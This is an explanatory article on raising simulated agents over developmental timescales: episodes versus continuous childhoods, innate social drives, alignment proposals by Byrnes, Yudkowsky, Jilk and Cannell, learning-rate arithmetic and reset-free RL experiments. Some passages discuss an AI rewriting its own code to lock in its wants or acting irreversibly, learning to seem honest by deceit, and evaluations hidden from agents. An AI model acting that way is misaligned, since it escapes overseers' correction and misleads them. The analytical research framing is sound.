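# Continual learning over developmental timescales in simulated social agents

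## What a simulated childhood is and why researchers would run one

A simulated childhood is a long simulation in which an artificial agent starts with almost no knowledge, lives among other agents, and learns from experience until it behaves like an adult of its world. The idea comes from AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from acting against people's interests. Some researchers in the field suspect that human kindness, guilt and loyalty grow out of a limited set of inborn reactions, and that engineers could build similar reactions into machines. Before relying on such a machine, they would want to test a candidate reaction by building it into a simulated infant and observing how the infant develops.

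Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety, has argued for the first half of this plan. In *Conclusion* (2022, revised 2026), the last post of his series on "brain-like" AI, he gives top priority to working out which inborn reactions underlie human social life and how they lead, after a lifetime of learning, to moral thought and behaviour. Jacob Cannell's essay *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022) is closer to an experimental protocol, proposing to raise agents of a given design among other agents in simulated worlds and score the design on altruism.

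The smallest useful simulated childhood has two characters, an infant and a caregiver, who live in a small house. The caregiver feeds the infant, picks it up when it cries, and sometimes leaves and comes back. The infant can look, cry and crawl, and later walk and fetch things.

### Reinforcement learning and the episode

Such an infant usually learns through reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an agent improves by trial and error. At each time step the agent is in some state (hungry, with the caregiver in the next room), takes an action (crying) and receives a reward, a single number that is positive for good outcomes and negative for bad ones. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Learning changes the policy so that the agent receives more reward over time.

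Later rewards usually count for less than immediate ones, which is what "discounting" means. The standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, gives the agent's target, the return, as

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

where R is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. If every step pays a reward of 1, the sum comes to 1/(1 − γ). A discount factor of 0.99 therefore gives an agent that in effect looks about a hundred steps ahead. Discounting puts no limit on how long the past goes on affecting the agent. An infant that plans only a minute into the future can still carry a habit from its first week.

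Q-learning, a common method, shows where such a habit sits. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it can expect from taking action a in state s. After each step it moves that estimate part of the way towards what just happened:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × the highest Q available in the next state]

The reward is r, and α is the learning rate. Suppose crying brings the caregiver, her arrival gives a reward of 1, and later rewards are ignored. With α at 0.1 and a first estimate of 0, the infant's estimate for crying rises to 0.1 after her first visit, 0.19 after the second and about 0.65 after the tenth. If she then stops coming, the estimate shrinks by a tenth with every unanswered cry. A more capable infant would use a neural network instead of a table of estimates, and its habits would be stored in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.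 The learner is whatever part of the agent changes with experience in this way.

Researchers usually divide training into episodes, stretches of interaction after which the world resets to a starting state, as when a game restarts. This keeps the return a finite sum even without discounting, gives a stuck agent a fresh start, and lets many copies of the world run side by side. The textbook term for a task with no natural end is a continuing task. A childhood looks much more like a continuing task than an episodic one.

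### What each kind of reset would erase

"Reset" can mean three different operations, and each would damage the relationship between infant and caregiver in its own way.

A world reset returns the environment to a starting state while the learner keeps what it has learned. A broken cup is whole again, and the caregiver is back in the doorway. If the caregiver follows a fixed script, little else is lost. But if she also learns, a full reset erases what she has learned about the infant. The infant still expects her to tell its hungry cry from its tired one, but she no longer can. How the infant treated her before the reset, well or badly, also stops affecting how she treats it. An experimenter could exempt the caregiver from the reset, and that choice would matter much more than whether objects are reset.

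A memory reset clears the infant's short-term or stored memory of events but leaves its network weights unchanged. The infant still calms down when someone holds it, but it no longer remembers that the caregiver was away all morning or that she hid the toy under the blanket. How much the infant loses depends on the design. If the weights hold only general expectations about adults, and a separate store holds what the infant knows about this caregiver, then after a reset it responds to her as it would to any other adult.

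A weight reset returns some or all of the learner's weights to their initial values. After a complete reset, the child has the same body but is otherwise a newborn, with no memory of the history its caregiver still remembers. After a partial reset, the infant might still recognise her face but not know how to respond to it.

An episode boundary usually resets the world and the learner's memory but keeps its weights. A continuous childhood is a single run without resets, in which the world, the learner and its partners all carry their history forward.

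### The fixed part and the learning part

None of the three resets changes the source of the infant's rewards. *Two subsystems* (Byrnes 2022, revised 2026) makes a similar separation in the brain, between a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem that supplies its rewards. The learning subsystem, which Byrnes estimates is more than 90 percent of the brain, includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its adjustable connections start at random values, and its first outputs are useless. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified circuitry. It runs some reflexes by itself and sends the reward signals that train the learning subsystem. In Byrnes's example, people and squirrels have roughly similar learning machinery but grow up to do very different things because their brainstems reward different things, perhaps high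 social status for people and burying nuts for squirrels.

An innate social drive is a reward signal, fixed before learning starts, that makes some social events rewarding or unpleasant. Goals, by contrast, are learned. The infant may come to want a certain blanket, or to want the caregiver to stay home on rainy days, though no programmer specified either wish. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes reserves the word "desire" for such learned wants.

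A programmer can't write a drive that refers directly to the caregiver, because the infant's network starts with no concept of her and nobody can say in advance which weights will come to represent her. The drive has to work from crude cues instead. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2022, revised 2025) sketches how this might work for fear of strangers. Built-in sensors detect that some adult is near and set off an alarm by default, while a learned predictor estimates what the infant is about to feel. At the first meeting the predictor has no basis for predicting either fear or comfort, so the alarm goes off and the predictor learns to predict fear. If the adult stays and plays and nothing bad happens, the alarm fades and the predictor learns to predict comfort. At the next meeting, that prediction suppresses the alarm. In this way, a rule about adults in general can lead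 the infant to trust a particular person.

Byrnes offers that sketch as an exercise in applying his theory and does not insist that human infants work this way. The larger theory is unproven too. He lists checking his own neuroscience among the open problems, and a sympathetic essay in the magazine Asterisk describes the details as far from settled. His preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) still has "a sketch" in its title. This uncertainty matters less for the basic design of a simulation, because an engineer can build the division in by hand, with a reward function that never changes and a network that keeps changing. It matters more for choosing which drives to install, because a mistaken theory of human instincts would yield a mistaken list of candidates.

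The infant also never stops learning, unlike most AI products, whose knowledge stays fixed once training ends, a difference highlighted in the Asterisk essay.

### Judging a drive by what grows out of it

A drive's effects are hard to predict from its definition. Byrnes's best example is "Sympathy Reward", the pleasure people feel when a friend seems happy and the displeasure they feel when a friend seems to suffer. This drive need not make a learner kind, even though its definition suggests it would. *Social drives 1* points out that the learner can stop the displeasure by helping the friend or by looking away, and that looking away is often easier. The learner can also come to see the sufferer as an enemy, as unimportant or as not really a person. Byrnes is more puzzled that anyone ever attends to a suffering friend. He explains this by other drives, including the pleasure of being admired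 for one's compassion, and by anxiety that keeps attention on the problem involuntarily.

The definition of that drive does not show how an infant with it will behave as it develops. Suppose the caregiver sits down and cries. A crawling infant can't comfort her, but it can satisfy the drive by turning its head away. Two years later it could bring her a blanket, but whether it ever tries depends on how much it still explores, what else rewards it, and how firmly it has learned to turn away.

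Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, showed numerically the same gap between a reward and its results. Their agent lived on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. The experimenters scored the agent's fitness, which rose by one for every step on which it was not hungry. Drinking added no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions. With each one, agents learned over a lifetime of 75,000 steps, not divided into episodes, and the fitness score covered the whole lifetime.

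Many reward functions that took account of thirst beat the best of those that tracked fitness alone. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, a thirst penalty of 0.04. Fitness was quite sensitive to the size of this penalty. Some other reward functions kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time but produced lower fitness, because they made relief from thirst so attractive that it interfered with eating. Someone reasoning only about food and water would be unlikely to arrive at 0.04. The grid was tiny, the learner was a table of estimates and there were no other agents, so for social drives the experiment supports only the general lesson that researchers have to simulate the agent's life to find out how strong a drive should be.

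Researchers must also decide how much of an agent's life to simulate, which matters especially for Cannell's design. His agents would begin selfish, pursuing control over their surroundings because that helps them learn. They would shift towards altruism only after learning good models of the other agents around them. If Cannell is right, researchers who stopped the simulation early would record the agents as selfish even though they would have become altruistic later.

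### What can change over a long run

Some of what happens in a long simulation comes from the learning algorithm and has little to do with the drive. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network learns something new. For example, an infant that learns to play with a neighbour's child might get worse at calming its caregiver because both skills use the same weights. Loss of plasticity is a network's declining ability to learn new things after long training. An infant with this problem would keep treating its caregiver as it did at age two, even if she had changed a lot, and an observer might mistake this for loyalty. Researchers who judge a drive by the adult it produces have to check that they aren't attributing such faults to the drive.

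The caregiver changes as well. If she learns or gets tired, she is a non-stationary partner, meaning another agent whose behaviour changes during the learner's life, so that the same action brings different results. For example, crying brings her at once in the first month but may get only a sigh in the third year.

The timing of experience can also matter. A sensitive period is a stretch of development in which a given experience has a larger or more lasting effect than at other times. For example, goslings learn whom to follow in the hours after hatching. Path dependence is the broader idea that the final outcome depends on the order and timing of experience, and not only on its total content. Suppose two infants each get 500 days of warm care and 500 days of neglect, but in opposite orders. If the order makes them turn out differently, a test that shuffled those thousand days into separate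 episodes would remove the cause of the difference.

### Short episodes and one long life

Researchers hope that many short episodes can show what a drive would produce in one long life. Short episodes finish sooner and can run in parallel, and a result that appears in a thousand of them is much easier to trust than one that appears in a single childhood.

"Many short episodes" can mean two different experiments. In one, a single learner goes through thousands of episodes and keeps its weights, so it accumulates skill and habit but never a shared history with a caregiver who also remembers. In the other, thousands of newborn learners each live for a short time, and none gets past infancy. Evidence that one substitutes for a continuous childhood may not apply to the other.

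The relevant evidence comes from several fields. Theorists disagree about how far early life shapes adult motives. As a first approximation, Byrnes holds that childhood has little lasting effect on a learner that never stops learning, but he calls this oversimplified and thinks the childhood environment does matter. Machine-learning researchers have run experiments on agents that learn without resets, on forgetting and lost plasticity, and on partners who change. Others have reared artificial animals and infants in simulation. Studies of real animals and children bear on whether timing matters, and estimates of computing cost bear on whether a long run is affordable. The most direct evidence would come from giving the same drive to two sets of simulated infants, raising one set in episodes and the other without a break, and comparing the adults.

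## Arguments over whether early life shapes adult motives

Byrnes starts from a simple model in which an agent that never stops learning ends up with habits and wants that suit its drives and present surroundings, so anyone who cares how the adult behaves can mostly ignore its childhood. He has in mind a future AI system with a human-like learning algorithm, which its programmers would raise in a protected setting and then release. Reinforcement-learning researchers usually choose an agent's training environment, but Byrnes points out that here the programmers would choose only the early part of that environment, because the agent would keep learning from the real world for as long as it ran.

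He draws an analogy with parents, who often succeed in shaping how a child behaves while the child lives at home. After some years in a distant city, the child finds that quite different behaviour and beliefs fit better, whether or not the parents approve. The same could happen to the infant in the simulated house. It will tidy up if its caregiver smiles whenever it does, but the habit will fade once it lives among adults who never notice.

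Research on twins and adopted children is part of this model's appeal. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* (2023), Byrnes accepts that genes predict much of personality and that parenting, leaving aside abuse and neglect, has little effect on it. He also holds that people learn their goals and preferences from scratch, by reinforcement learning. These views are compatible if genes set the rewards and learning never stops, even though learning from scratch seems to leave everything to experience. Two people with the same rewards and similar adult environments would then gradually develop similar motives, even if their childhoods differed.

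Twin and adoption studies alone can't settle whether early life shapes adult motives. Byrnes's guide to them, *Heritability* (2025), discusses the limitations of their standard model, which divides the differences between people into genes, shared upbringing and everything else. A small share for upbringing means that the homes in the sample did not differ in ways that had lasting effects. A simulated infant could easily grow up in a home unlike any of those, so the result may not apply to it.

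Byrnes himself calls the model oversimplified. People from radically different cultures and religions end up with systematically different ideas of a good life, and severe deprivation in early childhood can do lasting damage. People with unlimited time and knowledge of many cultures might all settle into whichever one suited them, but nobody has unlimited time. An advanced AI system might also take irreversible actions early, while it still had its childhood wants. If it liked those wants, it could make them permanent by rewriting its own code, which is easier to edit than a brain. For these reasons he thinks the childhood environment is worth designing after all.

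Differences between cultures are weaker evidence than they seem, because most people who grow up in a culture also live in it as adults. Their motives may come from their present surroundings as easily as from their childhoods. People who emigrated as adults would be a better test. The points about irreversible action and self-modification avoid this problem because they depend on what a machine could do, not on comparisons between groups of people.

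### Upbringing needs something to work on

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI safety, argued against the hope that kind parents would make an AI system kind. He compares people who hold this hope to the heroes of a science-fiction story who take the control lever from an alien ship that can pass through asteroids and move it to their own ship, which then gains the same ability. In his comparison, the lever is loving care, which operates machinery that natural selection built into human children. People overlook this machinery because every child has it, and they credit a child's kindness to care alone because care varies from home to home.

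His biological example is an animal that grows a thick coat in cold weather. This animal needs more genetic equipment than one that always grows a thick coat, even though the cold appears to cause the coat. It also needs a way to sense cold and a connection from the sensor to the coat. An inborn response also doesn't have to resemble its trigger. For example, children who grow up hearing a makeshift mixture of languages develop a true language, with a grammar that nobody around them was using.

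Childhood can still matter. When the economist Robin Hanson asked whether a grown AI would at least depend on the environment that raised it, Yudkowsky agreed, but said its programmers would determine how.

Two simulated infants raised by the same affectionate caregiver could learn different things from her if one finds smiling faces rewarding and the other gets reward only from stacking blocks. The first may come to want her company. The second learns that crying brings her to fetch a block it can't reach, but her affection otherwise has no effect on it.

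Yudkowsky overstates the programmers' labour because he pictures them writing each conditional response line by line. A general learning rule makes behaviour depend on experience in thousands of ways at once, and the Q-learning rule fits on one line. One reader of his essay similarly objected that a program that can multiply any two numbers is simpler than one that can multiply every pair except 6 and 13. Making behaviour depend on upbringing therefore takes little code. But his argument holds up for the harder problem of getting the right kind of dependence, where kind treatment produces a kind adult and not one who is good at exploiting kind people.

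Researchers who varied only the upbringing, or only the drive, could miss the effect that Yudkowsky describes. They would need to raise infants with and without the drive, under both warm and neglectful caregivers, and see whether warm care changes the infants with the drive more than those without it.

### Installing the drives and then raising the agent

In a 2017 paper, David Jilk and three colleagues argued that it is appropriate to reason by analogy with people about "neuromorphic" AI, meaning systems that imitate the essential computations of human thought. They proposed that researchers first identify the human social drives and build them into such a system, which a loving human family would then raise.

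Jilk and his colleagues also suggested that drives towards social interaction may be essential for intelligence to develop at all. This would complicate any test of a drive. An infant without the drive would seek out people less and so learn less from them. Its coldness as an adult might then come from poor understanding of people rather than indifference to them, so a researcher would have to compare adults of similar ability.

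Byrnes thinks a loving family would probably work, but he doubts that it is necessary, practical or the best choice. The agent might run far faster than human speed, and hours of live conversation would then slow it down. He also suspects that children learn more by watching people than by interacting with them, citing the anthropologist David Lancy, who concluded that direct teaching is rare in most cultures and serves mainly to manage children's behaviour. If Byrnes is right, an agent might learn most of what it needs from video. He labels all of this speculation.

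How well video could replace live interaction depends on the drive. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes says that watching videos could engage Sympathy Reward but not "Approval Reward", his name for the pleasure of being liked or admired. The people in a film can't respond to the viewer's behavior, so they can't approve of the viewer. An infant with Approval Reward needs live partners, and if those partners remember how it treated them, resetting the world changes what it learns. Resets might do much less harm to an infant with only Sympathy Reward.

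One of Jilk's co-authors has since lost confidence in the plan. *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually* endorses much of the 2017 paper's logic but not its "rather optimistic conclusions", which the writer had only half accepted at the time, as a compromise. The writer's reasons, given in the discussion below the essay, are that human social drives are hard to reverse-engineer and that even people who have them are not reliably good outside their own society, which an AI system would not share. The second reason fits Byrnes's starting model better than it fits a plan built on upbringing, because it attributes good behaviour to the adult's present circumstances.

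A motive can outlast the reason for it. In *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, Herd, Read and colleagues describe how things that predict a reward, such as money, become rewarding themselves. They call the resulting change in what an agent wants "motivation drift". They give the example of a Christian who began helping the poor in order to follow God's word and reach heaven. After losing his faith, he still thinks helping them is worthwhile, but for a different reason.

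An agent could instead recompute each want from a fixed goal and its current beliefs. It would drop a childhood wish once it dropped the belief behind it. Herd and colleagues warn that such an agent has another weakness, "representation drift", in which the goal stays the same but the agent's understanding of its terms changes. For example, a person who values pets might decide that cows count as pets. Whether childhood wishes persist is therefore partly a design choice, and both options have risks.

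The chapter does not settle how long an inherited motive lasts. If the former believer learned by Q-learning, his charity would fade, as the infant's crying does when no one answers it. It would last only if gratitude or self-respect reinforced it, or if he had so few chances to practise it that its old value hardly changed.

### Scoring altruism in simulated worlds

Cannell's essay *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* treats the question as one of measurement. He defines alignment as the degree to which one agent steers the world the way others would if they could. Researchers would place an agent in situations where its interests differ from those of others and its choice affects them. Panels of human judges, who could also inspect the agent's thoughts and history, would rate what it did, and narrow AI programs would learn to predict the ratings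 so that scoring could scale up. The agents would not know that anyone was judging them and would never receive the scores as a reward, so they would have no chance to learn to please the judges.

The most promising agents would eventually face a very high-stakes test. In one of Cannell's scenarios, an agent gains magical powers and can either bring all the other agents back to life and give them power for good, at the cost of its own life, or rule permanently while the others stay dead. He also suggests taking the other agents out of several finished simulations and asking them which winner's world they would rather live in.

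Cannell thinks the central difficulty is balancing his agents' initial selfishness with concern for others, so he expects their altruism scores to fluctuate, especially early in development. He writes that very altruistic adults may once have been selfish children, and that nobody faults them for it. He therefore wants many evaluations, so that researchers could work out how the scores change as agents grow more capable.

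His warning is sensible, but researchers could use it to excuse any bad result, since they can always say that a selfish agent hasn't finished developing. To make the prediction testable, they would have to state beforehand the age, or the level of skill at understanding others, by which altruism should appear.

This also affects how Cannell would manage the simulations. Because hardware is limited, he proposes to run several worlds at once, prune the ineffective ones and branch those where agents learn well and advance quickly towards the final test. If pruning considered early altruism scores, it would discard agents that become altruistic late. Even pruning for speed might favour one kind of character over another, and the only way to find out would be to let some slow worlds run to the end.

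### How long a starting point lasts

For the simplest kind of learner, one can calculate exactly how long early experience lasts. Let v be the infant's estimate of how good it is to visit a certain person, and let r be the reward from a particular visit. With later rewards ignored, the Q-learning rule becomes

v ← v + α(r − v)

Rearranging it as v ← (1 − α)v + αr shows that every visit multiplies the influence of everything earlier by 1 − α. If the learning rate can differ from visit to visit, the weight left on the starting value after n visits is

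(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − αₙ)

The "starting value" can be the infant's opinion at birth or at the end of its first year, as long as the visits are counted from the same point.

With a constant learning rate of 0.01, the weight on the starting value falls to half after 69 visits and to about 0.7 percent (0.99⁵⁰⁰) after 500. If the learning rate instead shrinks by one percent after each visit, so that αₜ = 0.01 × 0.99ᵗ, counting from t = 0, the rates sum to 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, and the weight levels off at about 37 percent.

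If every learning rate α is below 1, the starting value keeps a permanent share if and only if the learning rates have a finite sum. That share is the product of the 1 − α factors from each update. For small α, the logarithm of 1 − α is close to −α, so the logarithm of the product is roughly minus the sum of the learning rates. The product therefore shrinks to zero if the sum grows without limit, and approaches a positive number if the sum is finite.

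A shrinking learning rate does not by itself guarantee that early experience has a permanent effect. An infant that keeps a plain average of all its visits uses a rate of 1/t on visit number t. Because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, the weight of each early visit shrinks toward zero as visits accumulate, though it never falls below the weight of a recent visit.

The two infants who receive 500 days of warm care and 500 of neglect, in opposite orders, show how much this choice matters. Each infant starts with an estimate of 0 and updates it once a day, with a reward of 1 for a warm day and 0 for a day of neglect. After day 1,000, both receive 500 days of middling care, with a reward of 0.5 each day.

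| Learning rate | Warmth first, day 1,000 | Neglect first, day 1,000 | Warmth first, day 1,500 | Neglect first, day 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Plain average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shrinking, 0.01 × 0.99ᵗ | 0.63 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.01 |

Early experience has a permanent effect only on the infants whose learning rate shrinks. The constant-rate infants differ almost as much as they can on day 1,000, but the difference disappears within another 500 days because each infant reflects only its recent past. A researcher who stopped at day 1,000 might mistake that difference for a lasting effect of childhood. For the averaging infants, the order of experiences never matters, so a test that shuffled their thousand days into separate episodes would give the same result.

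Engineers often lower the learning rate during training to help a neural network converge. In a simulated childhood, this could give early life a lasting influence regardless of the agent's drive, while a constant rate would make that influence less likely to last. Researchers testing whether a drive makes early care matter should therefore use more than one learning-rate schedule.

Even at a constant learning rate, much of a starting value can survive a life of limited length. At a rate of 0.001, about 61 percent remains after 500 visits. The share that remains depends roughly on the learning rate multiplied by the number of visits, and when that product reaches 5, less than one percent is left. These figures quantify Byrnes's remark that time is not infinite. They also imply that an infant may outgrow its early view of a caregiver it meets every hour but keep its early view of an aunt it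 sees only at New Year.

The formula is exact for a single estimate or a table of separate estimates, but a neural network is harder to predict. Two networks with different early histories may reach different solutions, each good enough that further learning doesn't replace it. A constant learning rate therefore doesn't guarantee that the effects of a network's early history will fade.

### Bad starts that never correct themselves

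The calculation also assumes that the visits continue. An infant that chooses whom to visit can stop the visits, and then early experience has a permanent effect even if the learning rate never falls.

Suppose the neighbour is pleasant on 70 percent of days, which gives a reward of 1, and irritable on the rest, which gives −1. A visit is worth 0.4 on average, and playing alone is worth 0. The infant initially estimates the value of a visit at 0.1, learns at a constant rate of 0.1, and visits only while its estimate is at least 0. If the first visit goes badly, the estimate drops to 0.1 + 0.1 × (−1 − 0.1) = −0.01, and the infant never goes back. One pleasant visit followed by two bad ones has the same result. About 36 percent of such infants therefore give up within three visits on a neighbour who would have been good company, though they may go on learning about everything else for decades.

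Jerker Denrell and James March, who studied how people and organisations learn from experience, named this the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. They showed that the effect biases learners against new or risky options. The opposite mistake tends to correct itself, because an infant that thinks too well of a cruel neighbour keeps visiting and learns that the neighbour is cruel.

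This is another case of the finite sum because, counted over the infant's whole life, the learning rate for the neighbour falls to zero on the day the visits stop.

Some random exploration would help. If the infant still visits on one day in a hundred, a single pleasant visit raises its estimate from −0.01 to about 0.09, and the friendship resumes, usually after some months. A worse start would take longer to repair: from −0.5, the estimate would need about eight average visits to get back above zero, or some 800 days at that rate. The caregiver might also take the infant next door, or the infant might revise its opinion without visiting, by seeing the neighbour be kind to other children. If Byrnes is right about how much children learn by watching, the effect should be milder than in this example.

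A world reset can have the same effect as that caregiver. If every episode begins in the neighbour's kitchen, the infant gets fresh evidence about the neighbour even if it would have stayed away, and its opinion recovers. Researchers who ran only episodes would report that the infant gets over a bad start, but in an unbroken run the same infant with the same drive might avoid the neighbour for life.

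### What each position takes for granted

Byrnes's starting model assumes that an agent keeps learning at a useful rate, lives long enough, and keeps trying people and activities it once disliked. It also assumes that a single pattern of life best suits a given set of drives in a given world. This last assumption might fail even for a perfect learner. People may return whatever trust or suspicion an agent shows them, so a trusting agent and a suspicious one would each be right about the people around them, and childhood could decide which life an agent ends up with. If all the assumptions hold, though, the route to adulthood hardly matters, and many short episodes drawn from the adult world could replace a continuous childhood.

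Each of his exceptions removes one of the conditions. An agent that edits its own code to preserve its wants sets its learning rate to zero. An irreversible action, such as driving away its only neighbour, prevents the agent from having the experience that would have changed its mind.

Someone might want to stop an agent's learning once it has turned out well. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* presents this choice as a dilemma. If the agent's gut reactions keep updating from a fixed signal of good and bad, new technologies will eventually create situations where that signal no longer matches what the designers meant. If the updating stops, the agent's picture of the world will keep changing and the old reactions will lose their original meaning. Byrnes leans towards letting the updating continue, as already happens in people.

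He also considers stopping at a point after the agent has learned to win approval by good behaviour but before it has learned to do so by deceit. He doubts that such a point exists, because seeming honest is probably easier to learn than being honest. Researchers could test this in a simulated childhood by recording which the agent learns first.

Yudkowsky's argument concerns r, which determines which events in an upbringing the agent finds rewarding. It makes no assumption about how long the effects of experience last, so proof that those effects are permanent, or that they fade, would not refute it. Jilk and his colleagues have to assume more, because raising an agent in a family is worthwhile only if the effects of early care persist, if the agent can't become competent without that care, or if its later life continues to resemble life in that family.

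Cannell's plan requires early motives to fade and later ones to last. His agents must outgrow a selfish childhood, so they have to keep learning and stay in contact with others. An agent that drove everybody away while it was selfish might never get the experience it needs to develop concern for them. But once an agent has passed the final test, its altruism has to survive the move to a world unlike the one that produced it. A constant learning rate lets agents outgrow their selfishness but makes their altruism just as easy to lose. The plan works if learning slows down at the right time, or if the new world keeps rewarding altruism as the old one did.

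## Experiments that take away the reset

The debate over early life rests on the assumption that the learner keeps working for as long as it runs. Robotics researchers have a practical reason to doubt this. Resetting a simulator takes no effort, but a real robot needs a person to pick up the fallen mug or stand the robot back up. They have therefore tested what happens when resets of the world are rare or absent. The learner keeps its weights throughout these experiments.

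### From a reset every minute to one every few days

Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, gave the problem an early formal statement and published a set of test tasks for it, EARL. One formula covers both frequent and rare resets. Let p(s′ | s, a) be the probability that action a in state s leads to the next state s′, and let ρ(s′) be the probability that a fresh start begins in s′. The world then follows

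p̃(s′ | s, a) = (1 − ε) p(s′ | s, a) + ε ρ(s′)

At each step, the environment returns to a starting state with probability ε and otherwise continues as usual, so resets come once every 1/ε steps on average. A continuous childhood has no resets, so ε is zero. Researchers usually reset every 100 to 1,000 steps (ε between 0.001 and 0.01), so the agent runs for seconds or minutes at a time. Sharma and colleagues wanted algorithms that could run for 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps between resets, or roughly a few hours to a few days.

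They scored agents in two ways. Deployed policy evaluation tests the agent's current policy from the normal starting states and keeps the results out of training. Continuing policy evaluation measures the average reward the agent collected during its life. For the simulated infant, the first would measure how well it can calm its caregiver in a standard test, and the second how well the two have been getting on.

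A method can score well on lifetime reward but poorly on its final policy. In one task, a gripper had to carry a mug to marked spots. An ordinary algorithm collected as much reward over its life as any of the methods designed for rare resets, but its final policy scored 0.32 out of 1, while theirs scored 0.94 or more. An ordinary agent can keep collecting reward by leaving the mug on the goal, so it gets little practice at moving it. A researcher testing a drive would want both scores, because an infant can satisfy the drive while learning very little.

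EARL has six robot tasks, with resets every 100,000 to 400,000 steps. A comparison agent got resets about a thousand times as often. On a door-closing task, the ordinary algorithm scored 0. The comparison agent and one of the specialised methods, which also learns a second policy for undoing the task, both scored a perfect 1. On a peg-insertion task, the comparison agent scored 1 and nothing else scored above 0.02.

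A simpler experiment varied only the time between resets, from 1,000 to 200,000 steps, for a simulated cheetah and a simulated fish. Both learned worse as resets grew rarer. This is surprising for the cheetah, which only has to run across an endless plain. Sharma and colleagues attributed it to the way the algorithm builds each value estimate on the estimate for the next state, in a chain that now ran for 100,000 steps or more. They cut the chain every 1,000 steps by treating the latest reward as if nothing came after it. The cheetah then recovered, even without its position being reset. The fish did not, because it has to reach goals, and it must leave a goal before it can practise reaching it again.

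Agents that went a long time without a reset also drifted into odd places. The gripper spent its time in the corners of the table, and the peg got stuck around the goal box. But when agents did learn without frequent resets, their behaviour could be more robust. Starting the mug task from unusual positions reduced the frequently reset agent's performance by 37.4 percent, but reduced the performance of two of the specialised methods by only 2 and 14.3 percent.

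### Five robots with no resets

In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) removed resets altogether for five simulated robots. Swimmer, which moves like a snake, and the four-legged Ant have to travel forward as fast as possible. HumanoidStandup starts on the ground and has to get up. Reacher is an arm that has to touch a target, and Pusher is an arm that has to push an object to a target. The researchers gave the Ant's legs a wider range of motion so that it could right itself after flipping over.

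They trained each robot with four common algorithms, DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO, which all use neural networks but explore in different ways. For example, DDPG and TD3 add random noise to their actions, while SAC gets a bonus for varying its actions. They ran each combination of robot and algorithm ten times, for 3 million steps each time, which is a week or two of a robot's life by Sharma and colleagues' rough conversion.

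Without resets, all four algorithms did reasonably well on Pusher in most runs. On Reacher, TD3 and SAC usually learned decent behaviour, PPO mostly missed the targets, and DDPG learned the task and then collapsed in half of its runs. No algorithm learned to control Swimmer, HumanoidStandup or Ant reasonably well in most runs.

To find out whether the missing resets were to blame, Wan and colleagues added random ones with a probability of 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001 per step and left everything else the same. They took the best result of the three and measured improvement relative to a policy that acts at random:

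improvement = (rate with resets − random rate) / (rate without resets − random rate) − 1

The "rate" is the average reward per step at the end of training. If random actions earn 1 per step, an agent without resets earns 2 and an agent with resets earns 4, the improvement is (4 − 1)/(2 − 1) − 1, or 200 percent.

| Improvement with random resets (%) | DDPG | TD3 | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
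| Swimmer | 370* | 465* | 1,384* | 9 |
| HumanoidStandup | 35 | 47 | 201 | 13 |
| Ant | 37 | 46 | 150 | 34 |
| Reacher | none given | 0.6 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Pusher | 2.0 | −1.2 | −0.4 | 0.4 |

Asterisks mark the three gains that Wan and colleagues identify as statistically significant in their discussion. Differences without an asterisk are not necessarily due to chance. Reacher has no figure for DDPG because, without resets, DDPG ended up worse than random, which makes the ratio meaningless.

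The largest percentages somewhat exaggerate the effect. When an agent barely beats random behaviour, the percentage is calculated from a tiny baseline, so a moderate gain looks very large. Choosing the best of three reset rates also favours resets. Still, every algorithm did better with resets on the three hard tasks.

Resets made little difference for Reacher and Pusher. The experimenters moved Reacher's target every 50 steps and Pusher's object every 100, so these agents got new problems to practise on even without resets. The other three robots had to create all their own variety, which may largely explain why resets mattered more for them. This would matter for a simulated childhood, since a caregiver who brings new toys and moves the infant from room to room would also supply variety.

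### Stuck in one place, or always somewhere new

Wan and colleagues tracked where the robots went and found two kinds of failure. In one, a Humanoid trained with DDPG kept its torso at nearly the same low height and angle for long periods. Low height means low reward in this task. The agent did not explore enough to find the way out that existed, but a random reset moved it somewhere better.

A Swimmer trained with TD3 without resets had the opposite problem. It visited a wider range of states than the Swimmer with resets but still learned nothing useful. The angle of its front segment drifted from 0 to about −50 radians over the first million steps, roughly eight full turns. A full turn returns the segment to the same physical orientation, but the network received the cumulative angle. Without resets to bring that angle back near zero, the network kept receiving values that were new to it.

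Wan and colleagues then converted each angle in the network's input to its equivalent between −π and π, without changing the robot's movements or adding resets. Performance improved by 1,608 percent for DDPG, 347 percent for TD3 and 1,027 percent for SAC. The conversion can't move an agent out of a bad position, so these gains must come from removing the endless novelty in its input. DDPG gained over four times as much from the conversion as from random resets.

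A simulated infant could easily have the same fault. Suppose its inputs include a running count of the caregiver's visits. In short episodes the count stays low, but in a continuous childhood every new visit raises it to a number the infant has never seen. A designer could replace the count with the time since the last visit. Other kinds of novelty, such as the infant's own growth, are part of childhood and can't be removed this way.

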